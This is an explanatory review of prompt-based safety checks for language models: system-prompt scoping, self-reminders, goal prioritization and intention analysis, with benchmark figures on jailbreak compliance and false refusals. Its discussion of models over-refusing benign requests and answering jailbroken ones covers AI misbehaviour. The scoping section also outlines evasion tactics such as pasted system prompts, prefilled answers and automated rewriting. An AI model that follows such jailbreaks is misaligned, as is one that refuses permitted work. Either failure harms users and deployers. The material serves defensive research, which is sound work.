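# Chain-of-thought and prompting as a safety filter for language models

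## What is a text-based safety check?

A text-based safety check is an instruction, question or passage of written reasoning that makes a language model judge a request, or an answer to one, without changing the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it responds to text). The model may judge whether an answer would cause harm by helping someone commit a crime or hurt a person. It may also judge whether a request is within scope, the set of requests the model should answer in the product where it runs. Anyone who deploys a model can write such a check in ordinary English and use it the same day.

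### Why an instruction is only more text

A language model works on tokens, which are units of text such as a word or a piece of a word. It takes in all the text so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete. The deployer's instructions, the user's message and the unfinished answer form one sequence, with no separation between rules and questions, and each new token depends on all of it.

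The deployer's instructions come first in that sequence, in the system prompt, which sets the model's role and rules for every conversation. Willison (2023), a software developer who writes about language models, examined the feature when the AI company Anthropic added it to its model Claude 2.1, and found that the system prompt was just the text before the marker that opens the user's first turn. Anthropic promised that the model would follow this text more closely than later text.

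The system prompt takes priority over user messages only to the extent that training makes the model treat it that way. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) note that people often compare this priority to privilege in computing, but models learn it from examples and rewards rather than having it programmed in, so it can fail by accident or under attack. In one of their tests, the system prompt described an assistant for sales emails and ruled out other topics. A user asked for a "cold email" to the head of Apple about a subscription the user could not cancel. GPT-4o declined and explained its job, but Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, wrote the email.

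In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts language models with databases. A programmer can pass a customer's input to a database in a form that the database engine will never execute as a command. Inside a language model, David C writes, there is only ever the "next token", and training the model to prefer instructions over data adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites several evaluations in which even proprietary models did not reliably prioritize system prompts, and describes how a model can give too much weight to the user's request.

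### Harmful requests and requests outside the task

A support assistant on a bank's website might be asked when the branch opens on Saturday, for a poem about autumn, or for a text message that looks like it came from the bank and will get a stranger to reveal a passcode. The assistant should give the opening hours and decline the other two requests, but for different reasons. Writing the fraudulent message would be wrong in any product, while the poem is only outside the scope of this one and would be exactly what an assistant in a greeting card app is for.

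Different parties also set the two boundaries. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's account of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority, with OpenAI's fixed rules first, then its adjustable rules, then the instructions of the developer who builds the product, then the user's. (OpenAI calls the developer's text a developer message, but it is usually called a system prompt elsewhere.) OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* uses a request for help with making a bomb to illustrate the top of the ranking, where hard safety boundaries should prevail. Off-topic requests belong lower down. OpenAI's example is a recipe app whose developer has written only that the model provides recipes and culinary advice. If a user asks for the latest sports news, OpenAI wants the model to decline because the request goes against the spirit of the developer's instructions. Those instructions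 don't mention sports, so the model has to infer the boundary from the description of its job.

Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) call the second problem scoping in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*. They observe that models which refuse dangerous questions will still answer any irrelevant one, so shopping bots end up giving coding advice. *OffTopicEval* (2025), a benchmark for assistants with an assigned role, calls the problem operational safety and distinguishes it from filtering harmful content. A model's maker can train the model to refuse fraud before anyone deploys it, but cannot train in the scope of a bank assistant that does not exist yet. The maker can only train the model to follow system prompts in general and leave the bank to set the specific boundary in its own system prompt.

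### Four places for a check

A deployer can place a check before the request, in a separate question, in reasoning that precedes the answer, or after the answer. These placements differ in what text is available to the model during the check and in cost. Every token takes computing time, and OpenAI lists generating tokens as a side effect that may use up a user's time and money.

The option that takes the least computation is a line in the system prompt. The bank might write: "You are a bank's support assistant. Answer questions about accounts, cards, payments and branches. Decline all other requests, and never help with fraud." The last sentence is the check. It adds nine words to the input for each request and needs no extra call (one run of the model from input to finished output). Yunis and colleagues used much the same form in their experiments, with one sentence that named the permitted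 task and another that prescribed the reply "I cannot answer that" for everything else. The model never states a verdict, so any judgment it makes shows only in whether it answers or declines the request.

Such lines use few tokens, but models follow them less reliably as more are added. Mu and colleagues found an average of 5.1 rules per prompt in a collection of real assistants from two public platforms. They also tested five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on a text adventure game with up to 20 simple if-then rules in the system prompt. The success rate of all five fell towards zero as the number of rules grew, even though no user in the test was trying to break the rules.

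A safety check can also be a separate question that makes the model state its verdict before it answers. Delcourt, Baek and colleagues, who tried to confine two small models to science and mathematics, first asked the model whether a question belonged to those fields. Their strict version answered only after a "yes", while their lenient version answered unless the model had replied "no", so a vague reply led to a refusal in the first and an answer in the second. The bank's question could be: "Does this message concern the bank's services, and is it free of fraud? Reply yes or no." After a "no" to the poem or the fraudulent message, the bank's software sends a fixed apology without asking the model for an answer. Ordinary code enforces the verdict, but the model still produces that verdict by predicting text. The bank pays for a second call on each accepted request, and a customer asking for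 the opening hours waits a little longer.

The deployer can also have the model write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers in the same call. Faced with the fraudulent message, the assistant might write that the customer wants a text in the bank's name, that its purpose is to obtain a passcode, that this is fraud, and that it should decline. As described above, each new token depends on the text so far, so the written verdict becomes part of the input from which the model produces its answer. The answer can still contradict the verdict, and experiments are needed to show whether the reasoning affects the outcome. Some models have a thinking mode, in which they write a chain of thought without being asked. The reasoning can easily be many times longer than the answer, and simple questions, such as one about Saturday opening hours, don't need it. OpenAI also hides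 the chain of thought of some models from users and developers, except perhaps in summary, so a bank using one of these models pays for a check that it cannot read.

Finally, the model can review a finished answer: "Does this reply keep to the bank's services, and could it help someone commit fraud?" This check has the most information, because an innocent-looking request sometimes leads to a plainly harmful answer. It also wastes the most computation when it rejects an answer. If a customer asks for a poem, the assistant writes it, a second call reads the request and the poem, and the software then discards the poem. The bank must either hold back every answer until the review ends or risk withdrawing text that the customer has already read.

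### Two kinds of error and four rates

A check can let through a request that the model should have declined or block one that it should have answered. Four rates measure these errors, two for scope and two for harm. The in-scope acceptance rate is the share of legitimate requests that the model answers, and the out-of-scope refusal rate is the share of out-of-scope requests that it declines. The harmful compliance rate, which many papers call attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that the model answers. The false refusal rate, or over-refusal, is the share of benign requests that it declines.

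| Rate | Example request | Model that refuses everything | Model that answers everything | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-scope acceptance | Opening hours | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Out-of-scope refusal | Poem | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Harmful compliance | Fraudulent message | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| False refusal | Opening hours | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A model that refuses everything scores perfectly on out-of-scope refusal and harmful compliance but is useless, so readers can learn little about a check's quality from only one rate in a pair. Tests of harm usually give the model no assigned task, so refusing the poem counts as a false refusal, but the same refusal is correct for the bank's assistant. None of the four rates measures the quality of the answers, so Yunis and colleagues also scored how well a model performed the tasks it accepted.

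False refusals can also do harm. Anthropic writes in its constitution for the Claude models that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'". For example, if one in every thousand messages to the bank is an attempt at fraud, a check with a false refusal rate of 5% refuses about fifty legitimate messages for each fraudulent one it receives.

A new prompt may reduce one error merely by increasing the other. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate the two effects with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

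d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that the model's refusals separate unsafe from safe requests better, and a lower c means that it refuses more readily. An assistant that refuses 90% of unsafe requests and 10% of safe ones has a d′ of about 2.56 and a c of 0. If a new prompt raises those rates to 97% and 25%, d′ barely changes and c drops to about −0.6, so the assistant refuses more readily but is no better at telling the requests apart. A model that refuses everything has a d′ of about zero, after a small correction to keep z finite.

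Gupta and Tanwisuth varied the system prompts of 13 models while keeping the requests the same. They wrote each prompt in a vague form, in an explicit form that stated conditions, and in a form that also gave a default for uncertain cases. Over these steps the average c fell from 0.506 to 0.435 to 0.363, while d′ stayed near 2.4 with no significant change. A model with exactly these average values would refuse 75% of unsafe and 4.6% of safe requests under the vague prompt, and 80% and 5.8% under the fullest one. Refusing more unsafe requests may be worth refusing more safe ones. The study counted requests for clarification and offers of safer help as non-refusals, so the 75% understates how often a model avoided a harmful answer. There is also less evidence for the strongest models, because GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro faced at most 30 requests each, while ten open-weight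 models faced 850 each.

### The hope and the doubt

Text-based checks are practical because they require neither further training nor access to the model's internals. If the bank starts selling travel insurance, an employee can add two words to the system prompt. Fine-tuning would require examples and another round of training to change the model's weights. Yunis and colleagues normally used 2,048 requests to accept and 2,048 to reject, although most of their methods still worked well with as few as 128. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, which a company that rents a model over the internet can seldom access.

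However, the model doing the checking is also the model being checked. Delcourt and colleagues object that methods built only on natural-language instructions leave safety "at the mercy of the model's interpretation". Suppose a customer writes that the bank's security question requires a poem about autumn. A model that takes the poem for bank business when it answers may well do so again when it checks. Small models have proved especially hard to confine with a prompt alone.

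David C advises designers to rely more on safeguards outside the language model, which limit what the system can do regardless of the text it produces. This is sound advice for a bank, because an assistant that has no way to move money cannot make a fraudulent transfer, however persuasive the customer is. But limits on actions do not stop the assistant from writing the poem or the fraudulent message. To prevent those, some system still has to judge the text.

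## Do reminders and instructions to examine intent reduce harmful answers?

Models with safety training usually refuse when a user openly asks for a fraudulent message. They are less reliable against jailbreaks, which are texts that get a model to answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In 2023 researchers began to test whether a few sentences added by the deployer could counteract jailbreaks, and three of their prompts became baselines for later work. The self-reminder has the model answer directly, goal prioritization has it write a short judgment first, and intention analysis has it state the purpose of the request in a separate turn before answering. All three take effect before the model answers, whereas a second call to a model can review the finished answer.

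### The self-reminder

In *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) placed each user message between two reminders, which together add 39 words. The first instructs the model to be responsible, not to "generate harmful or misleading content", and to answer responsibly. The second begins with "Remember" and repeats the first two points. Xie and colleagues took the idea from psychology, where people use reminders to keep to an intended behaviour. They reasoned that if a jailbreak can make a model adopt a new role, reminders around the whole message might keep it in a responsible one.

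Xie and colleagues combined 58 jailbreaks from a public website with ten harmful instructions to make 580 requests, and ran the set five times. ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, complied with 67.2% of the requests without the reminder and 19.3% with it. Its starting rate was high partly because the researchers kept only jailbreaks that worked against it more than 20% of the time. With the reminder, the rate fell from 20.0% to 4.7% for GPT-4 and from 14.2% to 5.0% for Llama 2 13B. It fell only from 86.7% to 69.6% for Vicuna 13B, an open model whose makers had put little emphasis on safety. The researchers infer that a reminder helps only if training has already given the model the values in question.

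The reminder's effect also depended on the request. ChatGPT still complied with 8.3% to 29.0% of attempts, depending on which of the ten instructions the jailbreak carried, and it complied with requests for misinformation more often than with openly malicious ones such as blackmail. In a separate test, the researchers tried to make ChatGPT reveal email addresses at one company. The reminder cut the success rate of single-step jailbreaks from 62.6% to 21.0%, but that of multi-step ones only from 93.2% to 80.0%. Two reminders worked better than one, and a single reminder worked better before the message than after it.

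To check whether the reminder had side effects, Xie and colleagues tested ChatGPT on twelve standard language tasks, including translation and summarization. Most scores barely changed. The largest drop, from 72.9% to 69.0%, was on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers suggest that the reminder made ChatGPT choose the cautious answer "neutral" more often. These tasks contain little that a model would refuse, so they are almost no use for measuring the false refusal rate.

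### Goal prioritization

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*, object that a reminder stresses safety but doesn't tell the model what to do when safety conflicts with helpfulness. Their prompt tells the model to put safety first and gives two worked examples, a harmless question with a helpful answer and a harmful question with a refusal. Each example includes a short passage of "internal thoughts" before the final response. The model follows the same format, so it writes whether obeying the user would break the priority rule before it responds. The deployer's software can hide this brief chain of thought from the user.

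Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested seven models on 20 harmful questions combined with 50 jailbreaks. Their defensive instructions cut ChatGPT's harmful compliance rate from 66.4% to 3.6%, whereas the self-reminder cut it to 28.1% on the same requests. The instructions helped smaller models less. Vicuna 7B's rate fell from 57.8% to 35.0%, while Vicuna 33B's fell from 68.2% to 19.2%. The researchers conclude that stronger models follow complex harmful instructions more readily but also follow defensive ones more closely.

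They also removed parts of the prompt to see which ones mattered. ChatGPT's rate was 10.5% without the written judgment and 10.8% without the two examples. The ranking and examples alone therefore achieved most of the reduction, and the written judgment lowered the rate by about seven more points. The judgment helped mainly against some kinds of jailbreak. ChatGPT complied with jailbreaks that assign the model a single role 25.0% of the time without the judgment and 2.5% with it, but it handled requests in altered or encoded spelling slightly better without the judgment.

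The study measured helpfulness by win rate, the share of ordinary questions on which a judge model prefers the tested model's answer to an older model's. GPT-4's win rate stayed at 98% on one set of 100 questions and fell from 96.3% to 92.5% on another set of 80. Vicuna 7B's fell from 78% to 68% on the first set and from 72.5% to 50.0% on the second. Zhang, Yang and colleagues noticed that small models wrote shorter answers under the new prompt. A thin answer would normally lose the comparison, as would a refusal, so win rate doesn't separate false refusals from a general loss of quality.

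### Intention analysis

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, start from the idea that a jailbreak draws the model's attention away from the harmful question inside it. They split the exchange into two turns. In the first, the model must identify the "essential intention" of the message, focusing on safety, ethics and legality, without answering it. In the second, the deployer instructs the model to answer with that intention in mind and keep strictly to its own security restrictions. The prompt doesn't list those restrictions because the researchers found that a detailed policy added overhead with little benefit.

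At the bank, the first turn might produce the sentence "The essential intention of the query is to obtain a customer's passcode by deception," and the second should then produce a refusal. In the experiments, the extra turn raised Vicuna 7B's average time per request from 10.2 to 17.3 seconds.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues tested eight models on up to five collections of jailbreaks, some written by people and some generated automatically. Like Zhang, Yang and colleagues, they included the self-reminder as a baseline. The table gives harmful compliance rates in percent for some of the models in both studies. The jailbreaks differed, so only rates in the same row are directly comparable.

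| Study | Model | No added prompt | Self-reminder | Goal prioritization | Intention analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yang and colleagues | ChatGPT | 66.4 | 28.1 | 3.6 | – |
| | GPT-4 | 48.3 | 7.2 | 3.1 | – |
| | Vicuna 7B | 57.8 | 43.7 | 35.0 | – |
| | Llama 2 13B | 21.0 | 4.8 | 2.5 | – |
| Zhang, Ding and colleagues | Vicuna 7B | 79.0 | 48.0 | – | 2.9 |
| | MPT-30B | 70.0 | 51.3 | – | 8.3 |
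| | DeepSeek 67B | 60.0 | 5.4 | – | 3.7 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 13.8 | 0.1 | – | 0.1 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 4.0 | 0.8 | – | 0.2 |

Intention analysis clearly outperforms the self-reminder for Vicuna and MPT-30B, but it can add little where the reminder already works. Some of the very low rates may also be due to the scoring. On most of the collections, Zhang, Ding and colleagues counted an answer as safe if it contained any phrase from a list that included "I'm sorry", "illegal" and "unethical". A prompt about ethics and legality could make those words more common even in answers that go on to help. They used a better method for 1,560 requests with hand-written jailbreaks, where GPT-3.5 graded each answer for harm and agreed with human annotators about 96% of the time. The rate of harmful answers still fell from 48.4% to 3.4% for Vicuna 7B and from 55.4% to 5.4% for MPT-30B, so most of the gain for these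 two models looks real.

The gain depends little on what the model writes about the request. Before the second turn, the researchers replaced the stated intention with "[secret]" or random tokens. The more statements they replaced, the more often the model complied, but its compliance rate on the hand-written jailbreaks stayed below 10% even when no correct statement was left. They attribute the low rate to the two-turn format. The second turn also acts as a reminder after the jailbreak, which may explain part of the effect. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because Vicuna 7B still complied with 41.3% of these jailbreaks when given the self-reminder, which ends in the same position.

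Merging both steps into one instruction avoids a second turn but weakens the method for some models. On one collection of requests, Vicuna 7B complied with 73.4% without a defence, 5.5% with the merged instruction and 0.3% with two turns. For ChatGLM-6B, another small model, the rates were 45.8%, 39.0% and 6.1%. The merged instruction only tells the model to think about the intention and does not require it to write anything down, so a weak model may skip the step.

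Zhang, Ding and colleagues found that with intention analysis, the win rate on ordinary questions stayed within four points for six of the eight models, but fell from 78.8% to 69.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 86.4% to 78.6% for DeepSeek 67B. They still write that the method preserves general helpfulness. They did not measure how often the models refused benign requests that look harmful.

### Retests with other attacks and newer models

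The average result for a defence depends as much on the mix of attacks as on the defence itself. *Defensive Prompt Patch* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested two of the prompts on Llama 2 7B with six kinds of attack. The average harmful compliance rate fell from 51.5% to 6.3% with the self-reminder and to 10.0% with goal prioritization, the reverse of their order in the earlier comparison. Goal prioritization held five kinds of attack to 2% or less but let through 52% of the sixth, which consisted of automatically generated, readable jailbreaks. The self-reminder stopped all of those but let through 29% of another kind.

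Both prompts made Llama 2 7B much less useful in this test. Its win rate dropped from 81.4% to 64.8% with the self-reminder and to 34.3% with goal prioritization. Zhang, Yang and colleagues had found a smaller loss for goal prioritization on the same model, from 88% to 74%. Xiong and colleagues were proposing their own defence, which they had optimized on both harmful and benign requests. Most comparisons of these prompts come from researchers who are also proposing a defence, and they have less reason to tune the baselines than their own method.

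*Reactivating Alignment* (2026) retested intention analysis against a new defence on Qwen 2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. Intention analysis matched or slightly beat the new method overall, but it did poorly against complex jailbreaks, including a type that had succeeded at most 10.5% of the time in the original study. The paper's explanation is that the text being analysed can manipulate the instruction to analyse its intention. The paper's printed example of a failure uses the merged, single-step version of intention analysis, so the choice of version may explain some of the disagreement with the original study.

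The self-reminder looks weaker in recent work. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, used it as a baseline for four open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They calculated a safety score out of 100 from the harmfulness of answers to twelve kinds of jailbreak. The reminder raised that score by 6.2 points for Gemma 2 2B, 7.6 for Gemma 2 9B, 9.8 for Llama 3.1 8B and 10.9 for Qwen 2.5 7B. All four models stayed between 60 and 77. A combined score for knowledge, instruction following and fluency changed by less than one point.

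These modest gains probably understate what the original method would have achieved. Assogba and colleagues put all of the reminder text before the request, although Xie and colleagues had found that text on both sides works better. They also chose the wording at random from several variants, two of which told the model to ignore the surrounding instructions. Their graded scores are also stricter than the earlier study's search for apologetic phrases, which may partly explain why the reminder looked almost perfect on Llama 3 8B in that study and only moderately useful on Llama 3.1 8B here.

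Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, tested the self-reminder on harmful requests without a jailbreak. They simulated a hospital room where a language model plans a robot's actions, and gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another's medication. A judge model counted a violation whenever a response breached the American Medical Association's ethical principles. Without the self-reminder, the average violation rate was 54.4%. The researchers then added it for the 17 models that had exceeded 80%. Violations fell for 15 of them, but the average across these models fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%, and no model ended below 71.9%.

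Nakao and Takemoto also rewrote every harmful instruction as a similar benign one, which let them measure false refusals. With the reminder, false refusals rose for nine models, fell for seven and stayed the same for one, and the overall change was not statistically significant. The false refusal rate of MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, jumped from 7.0% to 96.3%, yet the model still committed violations on at least 71.9% of the harmful instructions. The significance test compares ranks, so it gives little weight to the size of a single jump. In a plain average over the 17 models, MedGemma alone would add 5.3 points to the false refusal rate, about as much as the reminder took off the violation rate. Nakao and Takemoto advise against using the reminder on any model without first checking its effect on that model.

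### Better discrimination or a shift towards refusing

These reductions could reflect better discrimination (a higher d′) or only a greater tendency to refuse (a lower c). In the study by Xie and colleagues, the self-reminder raised the share of harmful requests that ChatGPT refused from 32.8% to 80.7%, if every failed jailbreak counts as a refusal. That is an increase of 1.31 in z(H). If the reminder had only increased ChatGPT's tendency to refuse, d′ would have stayed the same and z(F) would also have risen by 1.31, so a false refusal rate of 1% would have become 15.5%. If the reminder had improved discrimination instead, the rate could have stayed at 1%.

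Scores on the twelve language tasks cannot distinguish between these cases. False refusals are most likely for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a bank customer's question about how to recognise a fraudulent text message. A model could refuse many such questions and still translate and summarize as well as before.

The win rates are more informative, at least for ordinary questions. Goal prioritization raised the share of harmful requests that GPT-4 refused from 51.7% to 96.9%. If GPT-4 had only become more inclined to refuse in general, a false refusal rate of 1% would have risen to about 31% by the same calculation. Yet it kept its win rate of 98% on one set of questions and lost under four points on the other, so it became better at telling jailbreaks from everyday questions. Llama 2 7B lost 47 points in win rate in the test by Xiong and colleagues, which is large enough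 to fit a general shift towards refusing, though poorer answers could also have caused it.

One plausible explanation is that a jailbreak adds instructions that compete with a model's safety training, and the deployer's text offsets them. The added prompt would then restore a distinction that the model already makes on plain requests. This would explain why Vicuna, which had little safety training, gained so little from the self-reminder. It also fits the small effect in the hospital simulation, where the models already obeyed plain harmful instructions without a jailbreak. Nakao and Takemoto give a similar reason, that a prompt can only draw on the safety-relevant representations a model already has.

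On this account, once a model is reading requests correctly, a more elaborate safety prompt should do little to help it distinguish harmful requests from benign ones. Consistent with this, Gupta and Tanwisuth found that more explicit system prompts made models refuse more readily but left d′, a measure of this ability, almost unchanged. By contrast, across all 72 models in the hospital simulation without the reminder, those with fewer violations did not generally refuse more benign instructions, which suggests that they were better at distinguishing harmful instructions from benign ones. Within the Claude and Gemini families, however, versions with fewer violations tended to refuse more benign instructions, although each family had only seven models.

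None of these tests shows how the three prompts affect the strongest current models. Nakao and Takemoto included models as recent as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 but added the reminder only to the 17 worst performers. The potential benefit has probably shrunk as safety training has improved. On Zhang, Yang and colleagues' jailbreaks, the self-reminder lowered the harmful compliance rate of the 2023 version of GPT-4 by 41 percentage points. The 2024 version complied only 11.9% of the time without any added prompt, and the reminder lowered that by less than ten points.

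## Can a prompt confine a model to one task?

A prompt against jailbreaks can rely on a distinction the model already learned in safety training. A prompt that sets a scope has less to rely on, because the deployer chooses the scope after training. Yunis and colleagues point out that a scope also rules out far more requests than it allows, whereas a safety policy usually does the reverse. They define scoping as a function f, where f(q) is an ordinary answer if the request q is relevant and a rejection, written ⊥, otherwise. Worse answers to relevant requests also count as a failure.

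### One system prompt and five alternatives

Yunis and colleagues tested three small open models (Mistral 7B, Granite 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) on requests from ten categories, including sentiment analysis (such as deciding whether a film review is positive), summarization, story writing, school mathematics and program execution (working out the result of a described function). In each experiment, they allowed some categories and wanted the model to refuse everything else. They used the two-sentence form of system prompt described earlier, which gave only the names of the allowed categories.

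They compared this prompt with five methods that learn from examples of requests to accept and to reject. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to reproduce a reference answer for each accepted request and the sentence "I cannot answer that" for each rejected one.

For each request, preference training gives the model both the reference answer and the refusal, and makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the other. The answer is preferred for accepted requests and the refusal for rejected ones.

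The probe is a small neural network that outputs "accept" or "reject" without changing the language model. The researchers averaged the model's activations over the tokens of a request at each layer and passed the result to the probe. The language model answers only if the probe outputs "accept".

Other researchers had devised circuit breakers for dangerous requests. Training changes the model's weights so that its internal representation of a rejected request is at right angles to the original one, while its representations of accepted requests stay the same. The model can then no longer write a coherent reply to a rejected request. Mistral 7B, restricted to sentiment analysis, responded to a request for a letter to the user's younger self with a long run of the words "words" and "TV". Such output counted as a refusal in the experiment, but a bank would need software to catch it and send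 an apology instead.

The last method applies circuit breakers after fine-tuning to try to combine good answers with firm refusals. All five methods kept the system prompt during training and testing, so their results show what each one adds beyond the prompt.

The fullest comparison used Mistral 7B in two settings. In the first, six kinds of language task were in scope, and the training examples for rejection came from program execution and mathematics. The second setting swapped the two groups. In both, the researchers also tested two kinds of out-of-scope request that were not used to train any method: question answering and general requests, such as one for a recipe. The table gives the percentage of in-scope requests accepted and of out-of-scope requests refused. "Familiar" refers to the kinds of out-of-scope request used to train the methods other than prompting. The prompt contained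 no examples of out-of-scope requests, familiar or not.

| Method | Language tasks allowed: accepted | Familiar kinds refused | Unseen kinds refused | Mathematics and programs allowed: accepted | Familiar kinds refused | Unseen kinds refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 90 | 70 | 42 | 84 | 33 | 28 |
| Fine-tuning | 99 | 95 | 28 | 100 | 99 | 52 |
| Preference training | 99 | 100 | 54 | 99 | 100 | 78 |
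| Probe | 81 | 100 | 91 | 96 | 100 | 93 |
| Circuit breakers | 90 | 100 | 79 | 84 | 100 | 96 |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 93 | 100 | 54 | 74 | 100 | 64 |

With only the prompt, Mistral 7B answered more than half of the unseen out-of-scope requests in both settings. It also refused 10% and 16% of the requests it was supposed to answer. In a separate test, the model often refused program execution even when that was the only task the prompt allowed. One possible reason is that "Program Execution" is a dataset's name for a group of puzzles, and a model that sees only the name may not recognise the puzzles as belonging to it. A bank could have the same problem if its system prompt says "retail liabilities" and its customers ask about savings accounts.

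Circuit breakers have exactly the same acceptance rates as the prompt because the method keeps the representations of accepted requests fixed, which preserves any mistakes the model already made on them. The probe refused the most unseen requests in the first setting and nearly the most in the second, but in the first it also refused almost one in five legitimate requests.

### Why fine-tuning can do worse than the prompt

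In the first setting, the plain fine-tuned model refused only 28% of the unseen requests, compared with 42% for the prompt alone. The fine-tuned model had the same instruction to refuse everything outside its tasks, so training apparently weakened the effect of that instruction on unfamiliar requests. The training set contained only two kinds of request to reject, mathematics and programs, so a model could fit the examples by learning to refuse those two kinds without learning to refuse everything else outside its tasks. In the second setting, the fine-tuned model trained on six kinds of request to reject and refused 52% of the unseen requests.

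Fine-tuning made the model better at telling requests apart even in the first setting. The prompted model refused 42% of unseen requests and 10% of legitimate ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. The fine-tuned model refused 28% and 1%, for a d′ of about 1.7. It was also much more inclined to answer. The d′ values are rough because they come from averages over different kinds of request. The gap between 28% and 42% is also uncertain, since each figure averages only two categories and the reported spreads are 16 and 11 percentage points.

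Some requests in the unseen categories may also be in scope. A collection of general requests probably includes some for a story or a summary, which were both allowed tasks in the first setting, so a perfect method might refuse less than 100% of them. This would affect every row of the table, but it would most penalise a method that had become good at recognising allowed tasks.

Yunis and colleagues tested the effect of diversity in the rejected examples by adding more categories while keeping the total number of examples the same. For sentiment analysis, circuit breakers did relatively well when the examples came from few categories, and fine-tuning improved considerably as the number of categories grew. The probe performed well throughout, although it sometimes refused too many allowed requests. The bank could therefore gain more from collecting fifty different sorts of irrelevant question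 than thousands of requests for poems.

The fine-tuned model also gave better answers. Task performance, scored from 0 to 1, rose from 0.25 to 0.46 in the first setting and from 0.15 to 0.26 in the second. Part of that gain is unrelated to scope, because the model saw thousands of reference answers to similar tasks during fine-tuning and none in the prompt.

### Narrow tasks and deliberate evasion

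A bank may want a model to answer questions about existing mortgages but not about new ones. Yunis and colleagues tested a similar boundary within one topic by allowing a single sentiment analysis task and rejecting the others. Every method except the prompt did well when training included other sentiment analysis tasks as examples to reject. When training left them out, the methods based on circuit breakers did best.

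They also tested whether users could get around the boundary. In the simpler attacks, a user pasted in a second system prompt that named the forbidden task, began with an allowed request and then switched, or ended the message with the opening words of a compliant answer. In the most elaborate attack, another model kept rewriting the request until it worked. On Mistral 7B, the prompt alone and plain fine-tuning both did poorly. Circuit breakers and the probe did better, but no method came close to stopping every attack.

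Fine-tuning and preference training changed the model's representations only near the end of the text, whereas circuit breakers changed them throughout. The researchers suggest that this may explain the difference, since broader changes may leave an attacker fewer ways around them. Counting missing refusals can also mislead. Requests encoded in base64, which writes text as a string of letters and digits, seemed to defeat every method, but the replies were mostly generic greetings or invalid code, which would not have given users what they wanted.

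The comparison is somewhat unfair to prompting. Yunis and colleagues describe only one wording of the system prompt, with no examples and no explanation of what each category contains, whereas they tried 35 combinations of learning rate and training length for fine-tuning. They also detected refusals by looking for words such as "cannot" or "sorry" in the first 30 characters of a reply. This agreed with their own reading of a sample of outputs, but it would miss a refusal if the prompted model explained its job first and declined a sentence later. A better prompt and a detector that checks more of the reply might narrow the gap, but 28% is far below the probe's 93%.

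Yunis and colleagues recommend fine-tuning or a probe in most cases, and circuit breakers mainly when the examples to reject lack variety. Circuit breakers were hard to tune, and small changes in the number of training steps could alter the results sharply.

### Classifying first, then answering

The prompt in these experiments had the model judge the request and write the reply in a single step. Delcourt and colleagues separated the two steps when they tried to confine Llama 3.2 1B and 3B to science and mathematics. Their strict version answered only after a "yes", while their lenient version answered unless there was a "no".

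The strict and lenient versions differ only in whether they refuse or answer when the verdict is unclear. Suppose a model judges 100 science questions and 100 others. In each group it gives the right verdict on 60, the wrong one on 10 and something like "this could relate to several fields" on the remaining 30. The strict version answers 60 science questions and refuses 90 of the others. The lenient version answers 90 science questions and refuses 60 of the others. In both cases, d′ is about 1.5. The rule for unclear verdicts lets a deployer choose which error to make more often, but it doesn't improve the model's ability to tell science questions from others.

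Delcourt and colleagues borrow an argument for strictness from information security, where a well-run system denies access unless a rule explicitly grants it. That makes sense for a database of customer records, but a bank's assistant that follows the same principle will refuse a customer's question about a missing payment if it is badly worded. Whether strictness is better therefore depends on how much harm comes from wrongly refusing a request and how much from wrongly answering one.

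Neither version worked in the experiment, nor did a system prompt that told the model to refuse other subjects. Each prompt either barely changed the results or made them much worse on all subjects, including the permitted ones. The worked example suggests how this could happen. A model that outputs "yes" for nearly every question will answer nearly everything under either rule. If the model seldom gives a clear verdict, it will refuse almost everything under the strict rule and answer almost everything under the lenient one. Delcourt and colleagues do not report how often the verdicts were unclear, so this explanation remains a guess.

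They had more success with a probe, a logistic regression that predicted from the model's activations whether a question was scientific. They trained one at every fifth layer and kept the most accurate, which was right more than 90% of the time. With the probe deciding which questions to answer, accuracy on non-science questions fell to 5% or less for both models, and to under 1% for the humanities and social sciences. Low accuracy on non-science questions was the goal, because it meant the model was refusing to answer them.

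The probe lowered accuracy on the permitted questions by 6.5% for the 3B model and 18% for the 1B model. Delcourt and colleagues do not specify whether these are percentage points or shares of the original score. The models started at 33% and 48%, and the lower score presumably belongs to the 1B model. If that model lost 18 points, its score fell to 15%, and the probe must have blocked more than half of the questions the model would have answered correctly. If it lost 18% of its score, it ended at about 27%, and the probe blocked nearly one in five of those questions. Even the smaller loss is hard to reconcile with the researchers' remark that the effect on the target task was minimal.

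### How much the classification test can show

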